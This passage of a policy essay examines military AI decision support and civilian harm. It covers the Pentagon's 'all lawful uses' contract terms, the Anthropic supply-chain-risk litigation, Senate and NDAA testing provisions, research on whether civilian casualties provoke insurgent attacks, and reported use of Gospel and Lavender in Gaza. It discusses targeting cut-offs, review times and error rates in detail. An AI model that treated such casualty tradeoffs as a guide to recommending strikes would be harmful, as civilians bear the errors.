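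Hegseth doesn't ask for this anywhere in the memorandum. The only civilians he mentions are the department's own employees. He wants officials to measure how fast they deploy AI systems, how quickly those systems complete a cycle of work, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A tool that makes a planner stop and compare two raids could score worse on speed, and it would get credit for the three people it spared only if someone counted their survival as mission impact.

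Hegseth also barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. A developer might worry that the ban covers training a model to give weight to civilian deaths. Showing an accurate casualty estimate beside each raid should be allowed, since it makes the answer more truthful. A model that hid the daytime raid would be harder to defend, and commanders would have good reason to object to it.

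What counts as "lawful" also depends on who interprets the law. If the law requires a commander to choose a feasible night raid, then the daytime raid isn't a lawful use. If the department's lawyers adopt the looser readings that Modirzadeh found among military lawyers preparing for a major war, more uses will count as lawful without anyone changing a contract. In practice, the phrase is likely to permit whatever the government's lawyers consider legal, unless a court or Congress disagrees.

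Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend. He has a point about some military uses. Staff can correct a model's mistakes in drafting supply orders, and a rival that adopts AI faster may gain an advantage. In targeting, many of the mistakes would harm foreign civilians, who get none of the benefit of moving first. Hegseth doesn't compare the two risks for any particular use.

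Hegseth also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. This could help civilians, because newer models may make fewer errors. But each version can behave differently, so testers would have to repeat their work for each one, including any long series of trials with protected emblems. He lists testing among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most American rules on civilian harm are policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive those that delay a new system.

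### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The new contract language led to a dispute with Anthropic that was still in the courts in November 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's usage policy was already looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

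In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude went on GenAI.mil, a platform for military and civilian staff. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

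Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

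Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

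The Pentagon had used two different statutes to label the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The results have conflicted from the start:

- On 26 March a federal court in California suspended one of the labels.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.
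- On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally.
- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

After the first two decisions, Anthropic couldn't sign new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, in breach of the First Amendment. The government first argued that the company might have secret access to models already running on military systems, but later backed away from this. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

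Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't perform some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A supplier that can't change a deployed model still trains the next one, and a customer that wants each new model within 30 days has little time to check for changes. That makes the fear easier to understand, though it applies to every company that sells models the customer can't inspect. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

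Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

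### What Anthropic asked for

Neither of Anthropic's two limits was meant to reduce civilian harm when AI advises a person who then decides on a strike. The surveillance limit protected Americans at home. The limit on autonomous warfare covered weapons that kill without a human decision, and Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for this, given how grave a mistake could be. The D.C. Circuit's April order refusing to suspend the label, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), described the cause of the dispute in the same terms.

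Under those terms, a planner could have asked Claude to rank every fuel depot in a country by military value and ignore the people nearby. The request would have broken neither limit as long as a person approved each strike. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later in the war with Iran.

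The limit on autonomous warfare might still have spared some civilians by keeping a person involved in the decision. How many would depend on what counts as autonomous. Once a person approves a target on Palantir's platform, software can handle the remaining steps. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model in such a system is conducting autonomous warfare, and about whether a reviewer with a few seconds per target has made a decision.

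The dispute was mostly about who may forbid a use of AI, though some news coverage and political speeches made it sound like an argument about whether AI should be humane in war. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, American targeting software will be no more careful about civilian deaths that the law of war permits, and a loss needn't make it less careful.

### OpenAI and Google

By 2025, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Meta had already removed bans on military use from their policies, according to Drinkall. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025 to develop AI agents for planning and intelligence, and Google, xAI and Anthropic won similar ones in July.

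After the break with Anthropic, the department signed a new contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Hegseth told Amodei that no other vendor had raised such concerns, which suggests that the Pentagon expected an easier negotiation. But that was his characterization, and it doesn't establish the precise terms that OpenAI or Google accepted. Some employees of both companies disagreed with the Pentagon's approach, and in March a group of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

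A buyer who cares about civilian harm would need to look beyond any of these suppliers' lists of forbidden uses. A model in a targeting system can recommend the daytime raid even if its contract bans autonomous weapons, and a model sold for every lawful use can be trained to suggest the night raid unasked. The buyer would have to test the models to find out what they recommend.

### State control and supplier limits

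A government answers to voters, legislators and courts for its wars, and its commanders can go to prison for unlawful attacks, while a software company answers mainly to its owners and customers. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

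The argument is strongest against limits that commanders can't see. They can plan around a ban written in a contract, but not around a model its supplier has trained to leave out certain lawful attacks. Thayer (2026) makes a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

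Supplier control also wouldn't always favour civilians. A company that thought its country too cautious could train a model to recommend harsher strikes, and nobody would have elected that company either. If a targeting system used models from four suppliers with different limits on acceptable harm, the danger to a family living near a depot could depend on which model handled the request.

Suppliers know things about their models that customers don't. A missile maker that states the temperatures at which its product works isn't claiming a veto over military decisions, and Amodei described Anthropic's limits in similar terms. A limit based on what a model can reliably do should be lifted once tests show that the model can do the job. Anthropic also had objections that better models don't remove. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei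 wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

A supplier's refusal can also check a government that loosens its own rules, as the Pentagon did when it cut its civilian-harm staff. But this check is weak. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the military to honour the contract, and when Anthropic refused to give in, the military turned to other suppliers. A limit in one supplier's contract protects people only if competing suppliers insist on the same limit.

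The case for state control seems stronger on the narrower question of how many civilian deaths a lawful strike may risk. The answer depends on the target, the war and the danger to one's own troops, and a software company knows little about these. The supplier's role would be to disclose what it trained the model to prefer and where it has found the model unreliable. State control will protect civilians only if the state sets a goal for protecting them. The January memorandum contains no such goal, so it would have to come from later policy or from Congress.

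### What the Senate bills would have tests show

In May and June 2026, American senators introduced bills on military AI. Just Security compares six of them and finds broad agreement that the Pentagon should test AI systems, but much less agreement on what a system must do to pass.

| Bill | What its testing provisions ask for |
|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators |
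| HALO Act (Schiff) | Trials with a realistic civilian presence, study of how people and software work together, and reviews for legal compliance during development |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life, without a clear benchmark |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life, without a clear benchmark |
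| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design and testing features that help people understand and oversee the system |
| WARP Act (Kelly and Cotton) | An assessment of how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it |

Elissa Slotkin's standard is the easiest to check. It is a condition for waiving the bill's ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, so it would not cover decision support such as Maven. If it did, Maven would have failed it on its early results at recognizing tanks, and by a wider margin in snow, where its accuracy fell to 30 percent.

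Matching human error rates may also be too low a standard when software speeds up a war, because the same error rate over more targets means more mistakes. None of the six bills covers the pace or scale of AI-supported operations.

A test of legal compliance would catch other failures, such as advice to bomb a correctly identified depot in a way that breaks the rule on precautions. Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to testing for this. It would also have operators assess a system's outputs for compliance with American and international law, so checks would continue after the system enters service. Testers would still have to decide which precautions count as "feasible", and two of them could grade the same recommendation differently.

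To find out whether software reduces civilian harm further than the law of war requires, testers would have to measure civilian outcomes. They could give a planning staff 100 realistic problems, let half the teams use the software, and compare the expected deaths and military value of the plans each group chose. The realistic civilian presence in Schiff's bill would make such a trial possible, but the bill doesn't set a target for the result. None of the six systematically requires an assessment of a system's effect on civilians before the military uses it, or a review of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian deaths.

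Mark Kelly's bill would write into law an office for civilian harm mitigation within the Pentagon's policy staff. That would make the office harder to abolish than if it existed only under Pentagon policy, but the bill doesn't connect the office's work to AI. Kelly also wants the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. If those records included the options the software displayed, investigators could later see whether a commander had passed over a less harmful one.

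### The 2027 defence authorization bill

Several of these ideas now appear in drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill Congress passes every year. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the drafts in mid-October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators from both chambers must agree on a single text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. Any of the provisions below could change or disappear before then.

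The Senate committee's text is more detailed. Its Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in and stop the use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the situation in which they are using the system. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, partly by how much human judgement is needed to limit harm to civilians. It would review each system's risk to "nontargets" at the design stage and again before fielding, and test the system in realistic conditions. It would also have to collect reports of failures and train staff to question and override the software's recommendations.

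The text would ban three uses: AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. Slotkin's bill has the same bans but allows a waiver for autonomous weapons, which the committee left out. Two of the three bans resemble the limits that Anthropic wanted to keep in its contract. If Congress enacts them, a supplier could accept "any lawful use" terms and the law would still exclude much of what Anthropic objected to. The overlap may be incomplete, because a lawyer could read "appropriate human judgement" more loosely than Anthropic would.

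The House version is less prescriptive, but Section 1524 explicitly addresses decision support. It would make the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. This seems to cover a model that proposes the daytime raid, even if an officer approves the raid. For the updated policy, the Pentagon would have to write its own rules on human responsibility, testing, record-keeping and reducing risk. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. Another provision, on doctrine for unmanned systems, would require only that these systems comply with safety and legal requirements.

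Neither version would require targeting software to look for a less harmful option when the law doesn't already require one. The Senate's reviews of risk to people who aren't targets come closest, because a reviewer who finds a high risk would have a reason to ask for design changes. The Pentagon would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

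## Whether restraint beyond the law costs military success

An official deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable will also want to know how many more battles and soldiers the force would lose by lowering that risk. General Pede and others who think complying with the law is enough expect these losses to be high in a large war. Supporters of further harm reduction often answer that killing civilians makes new enemies, so restraint helps a force win. Several researchers have tested this claim with wartime records from Iraq, Afghanistan, Vietnam and Chechnya. Most found that harming civilians strengthened the insurgents, but a careful study of Chechnya found the opposite.

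### Accidental killings in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), tracked attacks and civilian deaths week by week in Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Their data on about 169,000 attacks came from the American-led coalition's incident reports. The data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles press, hospital and morgue records.

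Troops kill more civilians where the fighting is heavy, and heavy fighting tends to continue, so a simple correlation between civilian deaths and later attacks would prove little. Condra and Shapiro instead relied on the role of chance in civilian deaths. Once one allows for how violent a district has been, it is largely chance whether someone is walking past a window when a stray round arrives. The number of attacks in a district one week strongly predicted the number the next week, but the number of civilians killed by the coalition one week barely predicted the number killed the next.

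One comparison grouped weeks in which districts had similar levels and trends of violence. For each civilian the coalition killed, insurgents carried out about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents the following week. The median incident killed two people and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so a typical incident led to about 0.9 extra attacks the week after. The rise lasted two to five weeks.

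A second method, which related weekly changes in attacks to weekly changes in deaths, also found that attacks rose with deaths, but by only 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death. By the same arithmetic, that is one extra attack for every 67 incidents. Condra and Shapiro warn that the methods use different samples and won't match exactly. Both estimates give a commander good reason to expect more attacks, but the first is about 60 times the second, which leaves little idea how many.

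The effect came mainly from cities and from districts where no sect or ethnic group dominated. Condra and Shapiro think the reason is that coalition troops, who could easily defeat insurgents they could find, needed residents to tell them who and where the insurgents were. Shootings and roadside bombings, which a tip can prevent, rose after the coalition killed civilians. Rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, fell.

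In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used newly declassified records of tips to the coalition and found that tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. This makes the explanation much more convincing.

### Six more clashes in Afghanistan

Condra and Shapiro also wrote a 2010 paper with Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, which covered some 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes in Afghanistan. They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to six more clashes in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

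The figure spread well beyond academic journals. PRI (2013), an American public radio network, presented it as evidence that sparing civilians also makes troops safer. But the figure is an average, and it is reliable only if the researchers compared similar districts. If a unit was starting an aggressive campaign, the campaign might have caused both more civilian deaths and more resistance.

The response in Afghanistan was slower than in Iraq and continued for months. Condra and Shapiro suggest that a shortage of fighters limited Afghan insurgents more than the danger of informers did. An angry resident can stop giving tips the same day, but joining an armed group and carrying out an attack takes longer.

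### A rounding rule in Vietnam

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found something close to an experiment in the Hamlet Evaluation System, the village survey that Dorsey criticizes. From 1969 the system combined answers to 169 questions into a security rating from one to five. The computer rounded scores at intermediate steps, so a hamlet with 4.4999 on one part came out a full grade below one with 4.5001.

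Planners considered the final grade when they allocated bombing missions. Hamlets just below a cut-off therefore got more bombs than nearly identical hamlets just above it. In a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody passed them on, the two groups did not diverge.

The bombing helped the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents it was meant to defeat. Overall, 38 percent of villages had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, and going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance of having one by 27 percentage points. The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points. Bombing also worsened a hamlet's next security grade, which made further bombing more likely.

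This last result suggests a risk in using software to direct strikes based on data that the strikes themselves change. The software could classify anger caused by earlier strikes as evidence that a place needs more bombing.

Dell and Querubin could measure only the effect of bombs that fell because of the grade. Planners with detailed intelligence on a valuable target would have bombed it whatever the grade, so the study can't show whether such strikes backfired. Dell and Querubin think their result applies best when an air war speeds up and intelligence doesn't keep pace. AI could put a force in that position if it produces targets faster than anyone can check them.

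Vietnam is a poor test of restraint beyond the law, because much of the bombing was careless. The rules of engagement let American forces attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the aimpoint. A force that took the law of war seriously today would already have to avoid many such attacks.

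Dell and Querubin's second comparison, which is closer to the question, is between neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between US Army and Marine areas. The Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines put small units in villages, used less force and paid for schools and clinics. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marine side less often, and residents there thought better of the Americans. But the study can't separate the effect of the lighter firepower from that of the schools and clinics.

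### Shelling in Chechnya

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near Chechen towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. He matched each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians hadn't shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in both for 90 days before and after the strike.

The average number of attacks per village fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelled villages' decline was larger by about half an attack, or 24 percent of their earlier level.

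Lyall had good reason to treat the shelling as close to random. Most of it came from a base whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times without evidence of enemy movement. Much of the rest came from a base where the soldiers were often drunk. Population, poverty and altitude barely predicted which villages the shells hit.

He suggests that villagers turned against rebels who couldn't protect them and whose presence seemed to attract shells. He estimates that the missing attacks would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, with a range of 25 to 120. The shelling killed at least 265 people.

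Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, accepts that rebel attacks decreased in the places the Russians hit, but argues that a local drop over a short period doesn't show that indiscriminate violence works. Rebels may wait, move elsewhere or recruit from the families of the dead. Lyall considered the possibility that rebels moved, and points out that most Chechen rebels fought in groups tied to their own villages. But his 90-day window is too short to capture revenge that takes a year.

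No force that follows the law could copy the Russians, because firing at random into villages breaks the rule of distinction. But Lyall's result refutes the claim that killing civilians always provokes more attacks.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference may come from what each study compared. Lyall compared villages that were shelled with villages that were not, so his estimate includes any effect the shelling had in restricting rebels' movement. Condra and Shapiro compared weeks of similar fighting in which the coalition happened to kill more or fewer bystanders. Shelling could suppress some attacks by pinning fighters down while the deaths it caused provoked others. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lyall found that attacks also fell after strikes that killed people.

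The wars also differed. The coalition in Iraq depended on information from residents, who could punish it by keeping quiet. The Russians relied much more on fear, and the rebels they fought were badly outnumbered. Dell and Querubin report that a later study of Afghanistan, by Lyall himself and two colleagues, found that harm by foreign-backed forces increased support for the Taliban.

None of the four studies compares a lawful strike with a less harmful lawful strike on the same target, which is the comparison commanders would most like to have. They also don't weigh the attacks that civilian deaths provoke against the attacks that a strike prevents. Suppose a raid in Iraq would kill two bystanders and lead to 0.9 extra attacks the next week, but would also break up a cell that was about to carry out three. The raid would still reduce attacks by about two. If the troops could wait until the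 bystanders had left and still catch the cell, they would prevent the three attacks without provoking the extra 0.9.

The evidence is therefore stronger for software that looks for a less harmful way to carry out the raid than for software that rules the raid out. In a counterinsurgency, the less harmful way will often also be the better military choice.

### The 2009 tactical directive

American commanders had accepted much of this argument before most of the research appeared. Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, told the Senate in January 2009 that civilian casualties were doing the United States "enormous harm" in Afghanistan. That July General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command, issued a tactical directive that restricted the use of force more than the law required. According to Shaver and Shapiro, officials gave civilian cooperation as one reason for the stricter rules.

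The directive allowed air strikes, artillery and mortar fire on houses only in limited circumstances. It required troops to have Afghan forces lead the way into homes and to stay out of mosques except in self-defence. Troops in danger could still call for heavy weapons if they had no other way to deal with the threat, but McChrystal wanted them to consider other options first, including pulling back.

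The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Total civilian deaths still rose, because insurgents killed many more people. American military deaths also rose, from 155 in 2008 to 499 in 2010.

Neither the fall in civilian deaths nor the rise in American deaths shows what effect the directive had, though supporters of restraint can cite the first and opponents the second. The number of American troops roughly tripled over those two years, so the risk to each soldier changed much less than the total number of deaths. Many of the new troops went to Helmand and Kandahar, where the fighting was worst. Roadside bombs caused about half of the American deaths in 2010, and a limit on bombing houses has little direct effect on such deaths.

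The fall in civilian deaths is also hard to attribute to one order. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, and more troops on the ground gave units alternatives to calling in aircraft. The directive took effect across the whole country at once, so there were no districts still under the old rules for comparison. It probably saved civilians, since it restricted the kind of strike that had killed many of them, but nobody can say how many it saved.

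Its opponents often cite the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009. Insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops in a valley near the Pakistani border, and officers at a nearby base refused or delayed repeated requests for artillery. Five Americans died. Some survivors blamed the new rules, but an Army investigation mainly blamed poor leadership at the base, where senior officers had been absent from the operations centre.

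Both explanations may be partly right. The directive allowed fire in an emergency, but a junior officer who fears the consequences of killing a villager may hesitate to use it even then. When General David Petraeus revised the directive in 2010, he told subordinate commanders not to add restrictions of their own without his approval, which suggests that some had been doing so.

### Mullah Omar and the 45 days

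David Deptula, who helped run the air war over Afghanistan in 2001, thinks restraint also leads to more deaths by letting important enemies escape. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the war's first night, and suggested that people died as a result.

Nobody knows how much killing Omar in October 2001 would have achieved. The Taliban were about to lose power and might have split or surrendered without him. They might also have chosen another leader, as they did after he died in 2013, eight years before they retook Kabul. Even if the four unidentified people near him were civilians, the law would probably have allowed the strike, given how important he was. Restraint beyond the law therefore seems to have led the force to miss a valuable target.

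Such stories are also one-sided, because people remember the famous targets who escaped. If the coalition had called off its 2015 strike on Basim Razzo's house in Mosul, it would have lost nothing, and nobody would have told a story about it. Demanding more certainty would also have sacrificed little military advantage in the many deadly strikes where Khan and Gopal found no Islamic State target nearby.

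Deptula also complains that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He doesn't give an average. How much such a delay matters militarily depends on the target. An oil refinery will still be there, though it may have earned the enemy money in the meantime. A commander who sleeps in a different house every night will have moved, and the information about him will be useless.

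### What carries over to a large war

Almost all of this evidence comes from wars in which a powerful army fought insurgents among civilians. Condra and Shapiro limit their conclusion to wars of this kind, where the government is far stronger and mainly needs to find its enemy. They expect the relationship could be very different where insurgents are short of fighters, and it could differ even more in a war between two states.

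A Chinese fleet in the Taiwan Strait doesn't depend on villagers to hide it, so sparing civilians in a coastal city would bring no tips about where the ships are. In a land war, sparing civilians may still bring some tips. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainians reported the positions of Russian units through a government chatbot. An army fighting through inhabited towns might get similar help, and could lose it by killing the people who provide it.

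Restraint may also have benefits that counting attacks would not reveal. Allies may withdraw bases or support after a strike like the one in Hawija, and an army that occupies a city has to govern the people it bombed. American officials had such effects in mind when they warned the inspector general that cutting the civilian-harm program could endanger missions. These benefits are plausible, but the case for them relies more on judgement than on measurement.

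The evidence that restraint would reduce military success in a large war is no better. The training exercises that Pede and Major Young describe don't compare the same battle under looser and tighter rules.

A wargame could make that comparison. Two groups of officers could fight the same campaign 20 times each, one group limited only by the law and the other also by a low civilian casualty cut-off. The organizers would count the enemy launchers that escaped, the troops lost and the civilians killed. The game would still show the drawbacks of restraint better than its benefits, because the designers would have to invent how civilians and allies react.

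### Delay, forgone targets and danger to troops

People who argue about how restraint affects military success often combine three different drawbacks. A check may delay a strike, a limit may forbid it, or soldiers may face more danger because they can't use a heavier weapon. Houston Cantwell's choice to wait for the gunship only delayed an attack. The decision about Mullah Omar meant giving up the target. At Ganjgal, the men in the valley suffered because of the delay.

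AI can help most with delay, because a program can check for civilians much faster than a staff can. In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested a tool that gives targeting teams real-time recommendations, partly to speed up their work.

The time saved matters most against targets that move. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. About 49 percent of launchers would leave during a 20-minute check, but only about 6 percent would leave during a two-minute check. The faster check would remove much of the conflict between checking for civilians and hitting launchers.

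But faster software doesn't help if the staff are waiting for something else. Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy restrictions, not a lack of intelligence or technology, limited decisions early in the Afghan war. If one general has to approve every bomb, the file will reach him sooner but still have to wait for his approval. No program can provide certainty that a strike will harm nobody, so a rule that requires it, as one did for some targets in Syria, will still cause long delays. Software also can't shorten the wait when a strike is put off until night or until workers have left a factory.

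AI can reduce the number of targets that forces forgo because of doubt. Better sensors and analysis might have shown whether the four people near Omar were guards. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told the magazine that AI could model how a weapon would affect local building materials and terrain. Such a model might show that a smaller bomb would destroy a command post and leave the apartments next door standing, which would make an attack possible under a strict limit.

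If civilians are present and there is no less harmful way to strike, better software can't bring the strike within a force's casualty limit. It may even increase the number of targets the force forgoes. Suppose a force forbids strikes expected to cause any civilian casualties, and its analysts miss the civilians near 30 of every 100 targets. A program that detects them all would stop 30 strikes that would otherwise have gone ahead. Its users might complain that the AI had made them less effective, although it had only detected civilians their strikes would have harmed.

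Danger to one's own troops is the hardest of these drawbacks for AI to reduce. A drone can look inside a house before soldiers enter it, and a planning program can find a gunship that is 15 minutes away. Both let soldiers take more care without taking more risk. However, a platoon may be pinned down by gunmen in a house with a family inside when the only weapon available is a large bomb. The program can report that the family is there, but it can't make sparing them any less dangerous for the platoon.

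Someone then has to decide how much risk the soldiers should accept for the family, the question that divided Walzer from Kasher and Yadlin. A commander could settle part of it in advance, for instance by ordering troops to withdraw if they safely can before anyone bombs an occupied house. McChrystal's directive did roughly this. Software could remind an officer of that order and show a safe route out, but the officer would still have to judge whether the platoon could reach it alive.

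## What AI targeting support has done to civilians in Gaza and Iran

Militaries have used AI on a large scale to propose targets in two recent wars: Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Neither the Israeli nor the American government has published records of what the software proposed, what people changed and whom each strike killed. Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, from official denials and, for Iran, from UN investigators.

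### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender reportedly scores people. The military has publicly described Gospel as a tool that helps its analysts produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that its targeting software produced 100 new targets in a day during the 2021 war, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. Israeli forces attacked about half of those 100 targets.

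Lavender became publicly known in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that around 90 percent were linked to Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

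The officers also described typical mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, because they communicated in ways similar to militants. It could also mark someone who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

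This dispute is partly about words. A database that combines signs into a score from 1 to 100 makes predictions, whatever its owner calls it, while one that only displays records side by side does not. The two sides also disagree about whether analysts really checked each target, and outsiders would need the military's review records to settle that.

### Errors and 20-second reviews

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That figure isn't an estimate of deaths, because nobody has published how many people on the list Israeli forces attacked. The sample may also have understated the problem, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a link to the organisation doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target.

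At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, or about 12 days for 100 reviewers working ten hours a day. A large army could do that in a war that lasted years. The officers' account therefore suggests that commanders chose short reviews even though the software didn't require them.

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at evidence that Lavender hadn't considered. A reviewer who found out when a phone had changed hands could have cleared its new owner. A program that only screened for legality would probably have missed the mistake, because it would have used Lavender's label to classify him as a lawful target. A program built to minimize civilian deaths would also have counted him as a fighter, though it might have spared his family.

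### Raised cut-offs or software

When a strike hits a home, most of the dead may be the target's family and neighbours. The officers who spoke to +972 said that Israeli commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and more than 100 to kill some senior militant commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had usually been below ten, and often five or zero. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules changed after the Hamas attack on 7 October, but said its forces complied with the law.

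The American cut-off in the 2003 Iraq war was higher, at 30 expected civilian deaths. The Israeli limits were so permissive because they reportedly applied to junior fighters, who numbered in the thousands and whose deaths each brought little military advantage. A civilian toll that might be proportionate in a strike on a brigade commander can be excessive in a strike on a new recruit.

The cut-offs can matter more than Lavender's errors. Suppose a force bombs 1,000 men in their homes, 100 of whom are civilians identified by mistake, and each strike also kills three civilian bystanders on average. The force kills 3,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 400 of them. If the force made the same mistakes but limited bystander deaths to one per strike, it would kill 1,100 civilians, saving 2,000.

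The software still matters, because the 1,000 names have to come from somewhere. The officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed homes only to kill senior militants, whom analysts identified one at a time. Lavender made it possible to bomb the homes of junior militants too. The looser cut-offs probably explain more of the deaths per strike than the software does, but the software helps explain the number of strikes. Nobody can divide the total deaths between the two without knowing how many people Israeli forces would have attacked using only lists made by hand.

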